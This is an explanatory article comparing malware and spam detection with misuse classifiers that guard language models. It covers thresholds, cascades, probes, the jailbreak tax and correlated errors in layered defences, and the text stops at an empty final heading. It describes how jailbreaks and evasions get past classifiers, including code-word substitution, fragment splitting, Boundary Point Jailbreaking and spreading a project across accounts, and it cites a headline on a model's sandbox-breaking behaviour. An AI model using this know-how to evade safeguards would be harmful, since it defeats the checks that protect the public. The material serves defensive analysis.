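# What malware and spam detection teach about misuse classifiers for language models

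## How malware detectors, spam filters and misuse classifiers work

A misuse classifier scores a prompt to a language model, the answer, or both for harmful use, and triggers a block when the score passes a set level. Developers add these classifiers to their most capable systems, mainly to stop help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because attackers can too easily get past a language model's own training to refuse such requests. In early 2025, Anthropic tested its Claude model with 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get past safeguards. The prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time against Claude alone and 4.4 percent of the time with classifiers added, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The test used a fixed set of prompts, though, and a real attacker can keep trying new ones.

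Malware detectors and spam filters are older technologies that do a similar job to misuse classifiers for language models. Malware detectors decide whether a program is malware, such as a virus, spyware, or ransomware that locks files until the victim pays. Spam filters decide whether an email is unsolicited bulk mail. For more than twenty years, both have faced people who earn money by getting past them and who change their methods when the defenses improve. Misuse classifiers have a record of only a few years, so we can use the older record to forecast how they will fare where the systems work similarly.

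### From a score to a decision

A classifier first converts an item (a file, an email, a prompt) into measurable properties called features. It then combines the features into a score, usually between 0 and 1, using weights learned from labelled examples. The system blocks the item if its score is above a set threshold and lets it through otherwise.

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless item that scores above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. A false negative is a harmful item that scores below the threshold, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier misses.

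Suppose a service receives 100,100 requests in a day and 100 of them are harmful. With the threshold at 0.9, the classifier catches 80 harmful requests and flags 100 harmless ones, for a false negative rate of 20 percent and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. The developer decides that 20 misses a day is too many and lowers the threshold to 0.5. The classifier now catches 95 harmful requests but also flags 1,000 harmless ones, or 1 percent. Ten times as many innocent users are blocked, and the harmful share of flagged requests drops from 44 percent to under 9 percent. These figures are invented, but whenever harmful requests are rare, even a tiny false positive rate can produce more false alarms than catches.

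Developers often decide first how many false alarms they can tolerate and set the threshold to match. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set theirs so that the classifier would refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. Where the stakes are higher, a developer may instead add a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier deliberately blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much larger margin for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model. One odd result, reported by the newsletter Understanding AI in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, was that in launch week the question "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model. The fault had gone by the time the piece appeared.

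Moving the threshold only trades one mistake for the other. To reduce both, the developer has to build a classifier that separates the two groups better, usually by rewriting the rules and retraining. Somebody also has to decide what counts as harmful in the first place, and here language models are harder than malware. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- prohibited use, such as writing ransomware
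- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (an authorised break-in to find weaknesses) and exploit development
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
- benign use, such as debugging and installing patches

"Dual use" means useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. A penetration test and a criminal break-in may involve the same steps. The difference is who carries them out and with whose permission, which a prompt may not reveal. Antivirus firms face a milder version of this problem with remote-administration tools, which both IT departments and intruders install.

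### The older detectors

The oldest method is signature matching. An analyst finds a malicious file, extracts a sequence of bytes or a digital fingerprint that identifies it, and adds that signature to a list. The detector compares every new file with the list. Signatures rarely raise false alarms, because harmless files seldom match them, but they catch only malware that someone has already identified, and a small change to the file can prevent a match. Early spam filters similarly used lists of forbidden words and of senders with a bad reputation.

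Learned spam filters replaced the lists with weights. In the simplest kind, the naive Bayes filter, each word shifts the odds that a message is spam by the ratio between its frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail. A word that occurs in 4 percent of spam and 0.1 percent of legitimate mail multiplies the odds by 40; the name of a close colleague pushes them down. In logarithms the multiplication becomes a sum:

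log-odds(spam) = log-odds before reading + Σ log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

The filter is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another, which they are not. It works well anyway, and no single word decides the outcome. Large mail providers then added evidence that does not depend on the text, such as the sender's history and reports from users. By the late 2010s the best filters blocked more than 99.9 percent of spam, when spam made up about 85 percent of email, according to the textbook chapter *Why Machine Learning and Security?*, published by O'Reilly. That figure is for bulk mail, where one missed message does little harm. A high average catch rate is less reassuring for a misuse classifier, which has to catch a few requests that might each matter a great deal.

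Malware detectors can be static or behavioural. Static detectors inspect a file without running it, passing features such as its structure, the text inside it and the operating-system functions it calls to a learned model. This is fast and happens before any damage, but malware authors can compress or encrypt a program's working code so that little of it is visible until it runs. Behavioural detectors therefore watch the program run, either in a sealed test environment or on the user's own computer, and raise an alarm if, for example, it starts encrypting hundreds of documents. Disguising the file does little to evade them, but they detect malware later, and some malware stays inactive when it detects a test environment. Commercial products combine all of these methods.

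### One request through a guarded language model

Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of its pipeline, and following a request to one of its models shows the stages. Other developers may arrange theirs differently.

A classifier scores the request before the language model writes anything. It checks everything the model is about to read, including stored memory, web search results and attached files, so material the user never typed can trigger a flag, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns customers.

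If the prompt passes, the model begins its answer, which it produces in small units of text called tokens. A classifier scores the tokens in batches as they appear and can stop the answer partway through. Anthropic's 2025 design had an input classifier that read only the prompt and a separate output classifier that read only the answer. An attacker could persuade the model to answer in innocent-looking substitute words, which the output classifier could not decode without seeing the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. People whom Anthropic paid to attack both systems found serious breaks less than half as often per attempt against the exchange classifier. This estimate is rough because it rests on 2 breaks against 13, and the two systems guarded different models.

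Reading every exchange twice over with a large classifier is expensive, so the same researchers built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a costlier one. In one version about a tenth of traffic went on to the second stage. A false alarm at the first stage does little harm, because it leads only to a closer look. The cheapest first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the guarded model, the numbers the model computes anyway while it writes. At each token the probe calculates

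p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* a list of learned weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. During training the researchers average the weighted sums over a sliding window of tokens, so that one odd token does not condemn a whole answer. The arithmetic is that of the word-weighing spam filter, a weighted sum turned into a probability, with activations in place of words.

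Spam filters and misuse classifiers are less alike in their training data. Spam filters learn from mail that spammers actually sent. To train its misuse classifiers, Anthropic writes a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude generates example prompts and answers for each rule, and Anthropic then translates some of these examples and rewrites others in the style of known attacks.

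What happens after a flag depends on the subject:

- **Refusal.** The system blocks the request. Anthropic does this, for instance, to attempts to extract a model's private reasoning. A classifier block is distinct from a refusal by the model itself, and Anthropic labels it with the category of classifier that fired so that software developers can tell them apart.
- **Fallback.** The system sends the request to a less capable model and tells the user. In Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, blocked cybersecurity requests go to Claude Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).
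- **Logging.** The answer may already have gone out, but the record stays. Slower and more powerful classifiers search past conversations for attacks that the live ones missed, as Anthropic set out in a 2025 safeguards plan, and staff can investigate accounts that set off flags again and again.

A misuse classifier can be separated from the language model it monitors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. It says that Fable is available to anyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations apply for access to Mythos.

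### Evasion, jailbreaks and attackers who adapt

Evasion means changing a harmful input so that a classifier passes it but it still does harm. A virus that gets past a detector but no longer runs does not count. Spammers have long evaded filters by rewording messages without changing their meaning.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards. The prompt must usually slip past the classifiers and also get the model to comply despite its training. Some jailbreaks yield one answer to one question, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most because a serious attack takes many steps and the attacker needs help with more than one of them. Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's tests of frontier models, likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently yields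 harmful and accurate information. The Frontier Model Forum, a body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak gets a zero for scope if it works on a single action or target and a three if it carries over to unrelated kinds of cyberattack.

An adaptive attacker knows that a defence exists and changes method in response. Spammers did this by sending variants of the same message and comparing how each fared, as O'Reilly's chapter records. The method requires patience and a way to see results, but no inside knowledge of the filter.

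### Lining up the two fields

The pairing in the table is an inference from how the systems operate.

| | Malware and spam | Misuse of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Item checked in advance | The file before it runs; the email before delivery | The prompt, with any files and search results |
| Harm in progress | The program's behaviour during execution | The answer, as the model generates it |
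| Where the detector runs | Antivirus software on the user's own machine; spam filters on the mail provider's servers | A hosted service on the developer's servers |
| What an attacker can test against | A private copy of the antivirus product, offline; for spam, a mailbox with the same provider | The live service, under an account, with attempts on record |
| Who supplies the harmful item | An outsider, with the user as victim | Usually the user |
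| What makes it harmful | Mostly what it does to the recipient | Often who is asking, and why |
| Training examples | Samples from real attacks | In Anthropic's case, largely synthetic text |
| Effect of a flag | Quarantine, deletion or the spam folder | Refusal, fallback or logging |

The parallel between a program's execution and a language model's answer is the weakest in the table. A behavioural detector observes damage on the machine where it occurs. A language model's answer is only text, and any damage comes later and elsewhere, if the user acts on it. In that respect, an output classifier resembles a static detector, which has to judge a file by its contents.

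Hosting is the largest difference in the defender's favour, but it disappears for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a classifier. Even when a model is hosted, its misuse classifier is more like a spam filter than a malware detector, and spammers managed to probe filters they could not download.

### Three predictions

The older record suggests three things about misuse classifiers.

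Layering classifiers helps only if their errors differ. Suppose two classifiers each miss 20 percent of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 4 percent of harmful requests get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss the same requests, 20 percent still get through, and the second classifier adds running costs and false alarms without catching anything more. Real pairs fall in between. Pairs that were trained on similar data, or that the same trick can fool, should be closer to 20 percent.

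**Robustness reduces accuracy.** Robust accuracy is accuracy measured after an attacker has altered the harmful items within stated limits. A spam filter that ignores every cue a spammer can easily change is harder to fool, but it also loses cues that helped it classify ordinary mail. Similarly, a wider safety margin leads to more refusals of harmless requests. The strict version of this claim, that more robustness always means less accuracy, already looks doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system refused less real traffic than the previous generation (0.05 against 0.38 percent) and resisted attacks better. A looser version is that more robustness still means less accuracy at any given level of technique.

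**Defenders make attacks harder but do not end them.** Spam filters became very good, but spam did not stop. Outsiders now measure how much it costs to break a language model's defences. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four models in July 2026 and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. In an older talk, Davies reported that his team had broken every frontier model it tested, though with far more work than before. Both findings fit the prediction that defences make attacks harder without ending them. If a model withstands a test, breaking it costs more than the testers spent, but a richer or more patient attacker might still succeed.

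## What an attacker must keep intact to get past a classifier

Classifiers are hard to beat partly because an attacker cannot change a harmful item freely. Altered malware must still run, and a jailbroken answer must still be correct and readable. Malware researchers have stated this constraint formally and measured how much defenders gain from it. Attackers who target language models face a similar constraint, but it has weakened as the models have improved.

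### Evasion as a search

Someone who knows a malware detector's weights can work out which feature values would pass. Turning those values into a working program is harder, because many combinations of values correspond to no program at all. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, therefore described evasion as a search among real objects, which they called the problem space. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker starts with a malicious program *z* and looks for the sequence of changes *T* that achieves

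minimum over T of score( φ( T(z) ) )

where φ converts a program into features. The attack succeeds if the score falls below the threshold. The search also has to respect four conditions:

- *T* uses only changes that the attacker is able to make
- *T(z)* still does what *z* did
- *T(z)* looks like an ordinary program to an analyst who opens it
- *T(z)* survives automatic clean-up, such as a tool that strips out unused code

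No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically. Attackers therefore test altered malware to check that it still works, for example by running it and the original on the same inputs and comparing the results.

Changing a program can also add features that the attacker did not choose. For example, an attacker might insert a call to an operating-system function because harmless programs often use it, but the call needs valid parameters and supporting code, which bring in other features. These may raise or lower the classifier's score, and the attacker usually cannot calculate their effect in advance. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a working evasion can exist only if some permitted set of feature values would fool the classifier. A working program with those values is guaranteed to exist only if the attacker can set every feature at will. Images come close to meeting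 this condition, because an attacker can change each pixel separately.

In practice, the conditions did not protect Android phones very well. Using 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the same researchers attacked a leading static detector and a hardened version that spread its weights across more features. They evaded both, taking a few minutes on average to disguise each app. They assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector, which real attackers seldom have. They only added code to each malicious app and left its harmful part alone, so the requirement to keep the malware working barely constrained them.

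### Features that malware cannot drop

Defenders want to rely on features that malware cannot lose without breaking. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) named these "conserved features" in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* and looked for them in malicious PDF files. Such a file often contains a script and an instruction that runs the script when someone opens the PDF, and removing either one disarms the file. Other features separate malicious PDFs from harmless ones only because malware writers don't bother to disguise them. One example is whether the file names an author, and an attacker can easily add a name.

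Conserved features are rare. The researchers found 8 among the 6,087 features that one detector used, and 7 among another's 961. When they used a standard statistical method to pick the 8 features that best separated harmless files from malicious ones, only 3 of those were conserved. Ordinary training data show which features differ between the two kinds of file, but not which ones an attacker could change.

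To find out whether conserved features help, Tong and colleagues ran an automated attack that tried to disguise 100 malicious PDFs. The first detector still caught 16 percent of the files, and the second caught 2 percent. They then simulated an attacker who changes feature values directly, added the simulated evasions to the training data and retrained both detectors. The retrained detectors caught 62 and 70 percent. When the simulated attacker could not change conserved features, retraining produced detectors that caught 87 and 100 percent. The unrestricted simulation probably trained the detectors, unhelpfully, on feature combinations that no working file could have.

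Conserved features are not enough by themselves, since harmless PDFs contain scripts too. A classifier that used only the 8 conserved features stopped all the automated attacks, but at a setting where it flagged 4 percent of harmless files, it still missed 11 percent of ordinary malicious ones. Those error rates are too high for a commercial antivirus product. This kind of classifier was also vulnerable to other attacks. When the researchers exploited a bug in how a third detector extracted features from files, a classifier that used only conserved features caught nothing, because the detector misread the files even though their scripts still ran. A classifier with the full set of features, hardened with the restricted simulation, still caught 98 percent.

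### What running a file exposes

Packing, the compression or encryption of a program's working code, hides that code from a static detector only until the program runs. The processor cannot execute packed code, so the program must first restore its original instructions in memory. Some behavioural detectors run files in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, where they can observe the program once it has unpacked itself and log which files it alters and which servers it contacts. Ransomware must eventually encrypt the victim's files, however well its code is hidden, so this behaviour is a conserved feature.

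Malware that stays idle in a sandbox still meets the constraint, because it only has to work on the victim's computer. Attackers can also use sandboxes to test their own files. In the PDF experiments, the attack tool ran its altered files in a sandbox and discarded those that no longer worked. Malware authors therefore have a fairly easy and reliable way to check whether a change made to evade detection has broken their malware.

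### What a jailbroken answer must preserve

A jailbreak can use almost any text, but the model must still recover the real request from any disguise and answer it correctly in a form the user can read. People who jailbreak a model are also less able than malware authors to check the result, although this is an inference, not a published finding. A malware author starts with a working program and can run each altered version, whereas someone who needs a model's help has no correct answer to compare with and may not know enough to spot a mistake.

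Researchers have the same difficulty. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, point out that judging whether a bomb design is any good takes considerable expertise. They avoided the problem by using questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse mathematics and biology questions, jailbroke the models and marked the answers. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the original model's accuracy that disappears:

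jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

Some attacks reduced the models' accuracy on mathematics by as much as 92 percent, while others barely reduced it. Attacks that succeeded equally often at getting an answer could differ greatly in how often the answer was right. Refusal training cannot explain the losses, because the least damaging attacks recovered nearly all of the models' ability.

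In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported a similar test on Claude Opus 4, using GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at about PhD level. The model scored 74.2 percent on undisguised questions. Two evasion methods, of the kind that had got past Anthropic's older classifiers, reduced the score to 32.3 and 49 percent, which are relative drops of 56 and 34 percent. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent, and an attacker using the first method would have done only slightly better than that.

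### Why the loss is not a guaranteed floor

The gap between their two results led Cunningham and colleagues to worry that this loss may not be a reliable safeguard. If one disguise weakens the model's answers much less than another, attackers can look for one that weakens them even less, so a developer can't assume that anyone who gets past the classifiers will receive poor advice.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models of different strengths and tested the models on five sets of mostly biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had developed them against real safeguards. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. On average across all the jailbreaks and question sets, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost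 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as it could before answering, lost 7.7 percent.

The table gives the percentage of questions that four of the models answered correctly on two of the sets. WMDP Bio mainly tests recall of biology relevant to weapons, while GPQA Diamond requires more reasoning.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, no jailbreak | GPQA Diamond, average when jailbroken | WMDP Bio, no jailbreak | WMDP Bio, average when jailbroken |
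|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 | 39.1 | 82.2 | 55.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 | 56.6 | 86.4 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

A jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored an unhindered Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets. Most of its remaining loss came from one set, on multi-step DNA cloning procedures, where its score fell from 97 to 73.2 percent. Its average loss on the other four sets was about 3.5 percent. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which will lose even less if the trend has continued.

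Nikolić and colleagues had found no such trend. Across three sizes of the open-weight model LLaMA 3.1, the largest roughly fifty times the size of the smallest, the tax stayed about as high for most attacks. The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study, 19 hide text in some kind of code, and stronger models are better at decoding. The attacks with the highest tax in the earlier study extensively reworked the instructions around a question, and a more capable model may not be able to undo that. Neither group tested the other's models, so this explanation is a guess.

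A more serious problem for the defender is that the best attack barely reduces the model's ability. Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each jailbreak got 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's current classifier. Elaborate codes got through 52 to 92 percent of the time, but the model lost about a third of its ability. Most other jailbreaks almost never got through. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that Davies and others published in 2026, got through 92 to 100 percent of the time on three guarded models and reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent. Versions that were better at fooling the classifier did not reduce the model's ability any further. Like the added code in the Android apps, this attack leaves the harmful part unchanged, so the need to preserve function hardly restrains it.

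The study covers only one company's models and uses harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Even so, Anthropic employees are reporting a weakness in Anthropic's own defence. They advise developers not to count on a loss of ability in a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to release.

Some evidence suggests that the loss remains large on longer work. In a preliminary experiment, the same group gave Opus 4.6 open-ended biology research tasks that required it to search the web and delegate work to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40 percent on average, compared with 8 to 15 percent on single questions. This could overstate a real attacker's loss, because the researchers adapted the jailbreaks crudely and a specialist might lose less. It could also understate the loss, because the coded jailbreaks left between about a quarter and three-quarters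 of each transcript in plain language, where a monitor could have read it, and hiding the rest might have reduced the score further.

Small losses could matter in a long project because they compound. Suppose a task needs ten correct answers in a row, errors are independent, and nobody catches them. An attack that reduces the chance of each correct answer by 7.7 percent leaves 45 percent of the original chance of getting all ten right. A 2 percent reduction, the loss that Boundary Point Jailbreaking caused in Opus 4.6, leaves 82 percent. A user who can check the work along the way would do better in both cases.

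### Reading the prompt and the answer together

A disguised answer is useful only if the user can undo the disguise. If the disguise is a private code, the key usually appears in the prompt, because the model needs it too. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, "food flavorings" stands for chemical reagents. The prompt and answer together contain the harmful meaning, and an attacker who removed it from both would lose it too. The meaning is therefore a conserved feature of the exchange but not of the answer alone, in the terms of the PDF research. Standard encodings need no key, but a classifier can learn to decode them without seeing the prompt.

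Splitting a harmful request into fragments scattered across one prompt has a similar weakness. An input classifier may not flag the fragments, but the model has to reassemble them to answer, and it often does so in its output. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often became detectable once the model began to respond, much as a packed program becomes detectable when it unpacks to run.

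In the comparison of the older pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, the paid attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, so an attack that ruined the answers did not count.

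| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.89 |
| Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Reported time to find them | 27 hours on average | 100 hours |
| Relative computing cost | 1 | 1.5 |

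The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 2.2 times, but the paper's rates give 2.1. The small counts behind both figures matter more than this difference. If the two systems had been equally easy to break and the 15 vulnerabilities had fallen at random across the queries, the exchange classifier would have had 2 or fewer about a quarter of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation because later Anthropic systems that also read whole exchanges, with a classifier that uses less compute in front, had rates as low or lower. However, the attackers in those tests worked under somewhat different rules.

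Cunningham and colleagues argue that guarding different models hardly affects the comparison, because earlier tests showed that a system's robustness depends mostly on its classifiers. If the difference did matter, it could have favored either system. Opus 4 is the more capable model and probably loses less ability when a request is disguised, which would make attacks on the new system easier to complete. It may also refuse more of the dangerous requests on its own, which would make attacks harder. The way the exchange classifier works is a better reason to prefer it than the ratio is.

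### Where the comparison with malware fails

Text has no equivalent of a sandbox. To observe whether instructions for growing a pathogen are dangerous, someone would have to follow them in a laboratory. The weapons tests avoided this by having a language model compare each answer with a checklist of what an unguarded model had written. This comparison measures how much detail got through, but not whether the instructions would work or whether the user gained anything. Nikolić and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether an attacker could have found the same information with an internet search.

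Dual-use requests are even harder for a defender to classify. Malware's harmful function is at least partly a property of the program, so a defender can look for traits that the function requires. The harm in a dual-use request depends on the user's intention, which is not a property of the text. An attacker can therefore evade the classifier just by asking the way a legitimate user would, without having to change the answer they want.

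The problem is smaller for topics with few innocent uses. Anthropic gives college chemistry homework as an example of what Claude should help with, and the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals as something it should refuse. The international treaty banning chemical weapons controls these chemicals most tightly, and hardly anyone outside a few authorised laboratories needs to make them. The content of a request to make them is therefore good evidence of harm, and in practice a conserved feature. The problem is larger in cybersecurity, where many requests have innocent uses. A defender could run a model-written exploit against a test machine, just as with malware, but this would only show that the exploit works, not whether the user has permission to attack the real target.

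Splitting a project into separate questions weakens the comparison further. Malware delivered in pieces still has to come together on the victim's computer, where a behavioural detector may be running, whereas a user can assemble the pieces of a harmful project in their own notes. Someone could ask about equipment in one conversation and about purification in another, perhaps under a second account or with another company's model. Each exchange may be harmless by any reasonable standard, and even a perfect exchange classifier would pass it, because only the collection as a whole is harmful and no single classifier receives all of it.

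This kind of splitting also makes more work for the attacker, although none of the experiments above measured it. The attacker has to divide the project into sensible questions, recognise bad answers and fit the good ones together, which are jobs that a more direct request would leave to the model. A trained biologist who is missing a few facts could do this easily, but a novice who does not know which questions to ask would lose much of the help that made the model attractive.

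## Layered defences and when their errors coincide

Every classifier misses some attacks, so antivirus makers and language model developers both use layered defences, in which an attack has to get past several safeguards. An extra layer can cut successful attacks tenfold or hardly at all, depending on how often it misses the same attacks as the other layers.

### When miss rates multiply

Suppose three layers each miss 10 percent of attacks and their errors are independent, so that an attack that has passed one layer is no likelier than any other to pass the next. The share that gets past all three is

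0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. Now suppose that 5 percent of attacks share a trick that defeats all three layers at once. Each layer still misses 10 percent in total, so half of its misses come from the shared trick, and the other half amount to 5.3 percent of the remaining attacks. Even if those other misses are independent, the share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

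or about 5 percent, fifty times as much. In general, if each of *n* layers misses a share *m* of attacks, and a share *c* defeats every layer, then

share getting through = c + (1 − c) × [(m − c) / (1 − c)]ⁿ

Adding layers shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change *c*. A fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce the total from 5.014 to 5.001 percent. Testing each layer separately cannot reveal the problem, because every layer has a miss rate of 10 percent whether or not the errors overlap.

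Layered defences are also weaker when their misses only partly overlap. If two layers each miss a share *m* of attacks, the share that gets past both is m² + ρm(1 − m), where ρ is the correlation between their misses. The table uses a miss rate of 10 percent.

| Correlation between the two layers' misses | Attacks that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
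| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 10.0% |

A correlation of 0.1 sounds negligible, but it nearly doubles the number of successful attacks.

These percentages describe a mix of attacks a tester chose, and an adaptive attacker does not have to stick to that mix. An attacker who drew from it at random would need about 20 attempts to get past the three layers with the shared weakness, compared with about 1,000 if the errors were independent. The attacker can then keep using the trick that worked, and nearly every request will get through until the developer fixes the weakness.

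The value of a second layer therefore depends on how many of the attacks that pass the first layer it catches. In Anthropic's 2025 test, classifiers cut the success rate of attack prompts from 86 to 4.4 percent, so they missed about 5 percent of the prompts that Claude would have answered (4.4 / 86). This calculation does not assume that the two layers fail independently, because the measured rates already include any overlap in their errors, but it holds only for that fixed set of prompts.

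False alarms add up across layers too. If any layer can block a request, and three layers each flag a different 0.1 percent of harmless requests, the system refuses 0.3 percent of them. A developer who will accept only 0.1 percent overall has to raise the thresholds, and each layer then misses more attacks than it did when tested alone.

### The layers of an antivirus product

A modern antivirus product checks a file in several ways, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

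| Layer | What it examines | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | How common the file is, who signed it and where it came from | Malware signed with a stolen certificate |
| Static model | The contents of the file | Packed code |
| Emulation | The program's first moments in a simulated computer | Programs that stay idle until the emulator stops |
| Behavioural monitoring | What the program does on the user's computer | Malware that works through trusted system tools |
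| Cloud lookup | The file's fingerprint and features, compared with data from all customers | Computers that are offline; files that nobody has seen before |

The layers complement one another most when they use different evidence. Packing can defeat the static model, and it may also defeat a larger cloud model that uses the same features. It is much less effective against behavioural monitoring.

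Vendors rarely publish how often their layers miss the same files. The best public evidence comes from testing laboratories such as AV-Comparatives in Austria, whose malware protection test gives separate figures for detection without an internet connection, detection with one, and protection after the tester runs the files that the scan missed. The figures rise as more layers operate, and products that rely heavily on the cloud do noticeably worse offline. Because the laboratory uses a fixed collection of malware, the test cannot show how well the layers would work against a malware author who adjusts a file until it passes all of them.

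### Combining weak defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong*, Warren He and colleagues (2017) tested whether several weak defences for image classifiers could be combined into a strong one. Two of the combinations used components chosen to complement each other, and a third used three detectors developed separately. An attacker who adapted to the defences could fool every component and every combination with slight changes to an image.

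Each added component ruled out some altered images, but enough remained that could fool all the components at once, so the combined miss rate was not simply the product of the individual miss rates. This result may not carry over fully to programs or text, which an attacker can't change as freely as the pixels of an image.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, found much the same for language models: layered pipelines stopped most existing attacks, but not an attack designed specifically for such pipelines. The researchers, from FAR.AI, the UK AI Security Institute and a machine-learning group called OATML, offer developers four pieces of advice:

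- Make refusals look the same whether a classifier or the language model itself refused, for example by having the model write the refusal in both cases.
- Run each request through every stage even after one has flagged it, so that response times do not reveal which stage was responsible.
- Keep the classifiers private, which means not releasing them or close relatives as open-weight models or as a separate moderation service.
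- Build classifiers that differ from any model an attacker could use as a stand-in, by training them on private data or starting from an unpublished model.

Some of this advice has drawbacks. Uniform refusals would remove the labels that Anthropic puts on classifier blocks for software developers, and running every request through every stage would eliminate the savings a cascade is meant to provide. The last item addresses shared errors most directly, because attackers can practise on a public model and hope that the private one has the same weaknesses.

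### How errors combine in a cascade

In a layered defence, any layer can block an attack. A simple cascade also uses more than one classifier, but the second, which takes more compute, reads only what the first flags, so any attack the first misses gets through.

Suppose a cascade refuses an exchange only when both of its stages flag it, and that the first stage misses 2 percent of attacks and the second misses 10 percent. If their errors are independent, the cascade misses 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8 percent. If the second stage would have missed everything that the first missed, the cascade misses only 10 percent, so overlapping misses do not hurt a cascade. If false alarms are independent, the cascade's false alarm rate is the product of the two stages' rates, because a harmless exchange has to set off both.

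In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade can be slightly more accurate than its strongest classifier alone, in tests on prompts about biological weapons. They suggest that the two classifiers made different errors. With its threshold set low, the first stage cleared many harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged, and few harmful ones that the second would have caught. They warn that this may not hold against an attacker. If an attacker gets a harmful prompt past the weak first stage, the strong second stage never receives it.

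They calculate the cost of a cascade as

cost = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of running each stage on an exchange and *f* is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. Harmful requests are too rare to affect the cost much.

The first cascade described in the 2026 study of Anthropic's classifiers used two separate language models trained as classifiers. The second stage was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the first was about a third of its size. The developers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10 percent of traffic to the second. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of that, matching the share that Cunningham and colleagues report, so any further large saving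 had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

According to the same paper, OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to detect whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, and sends only those conversations to a classifier that needs more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for harmful exchanges directly. Recognising a topic should be easier than recognising harm, and an attacker would have to disguise the whole subject. But every innocent biology question also goes to OpenAI's second classifier. This comparison is an inference, since neither company has published a test of one design against the other.

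### Making a linear probe reliable

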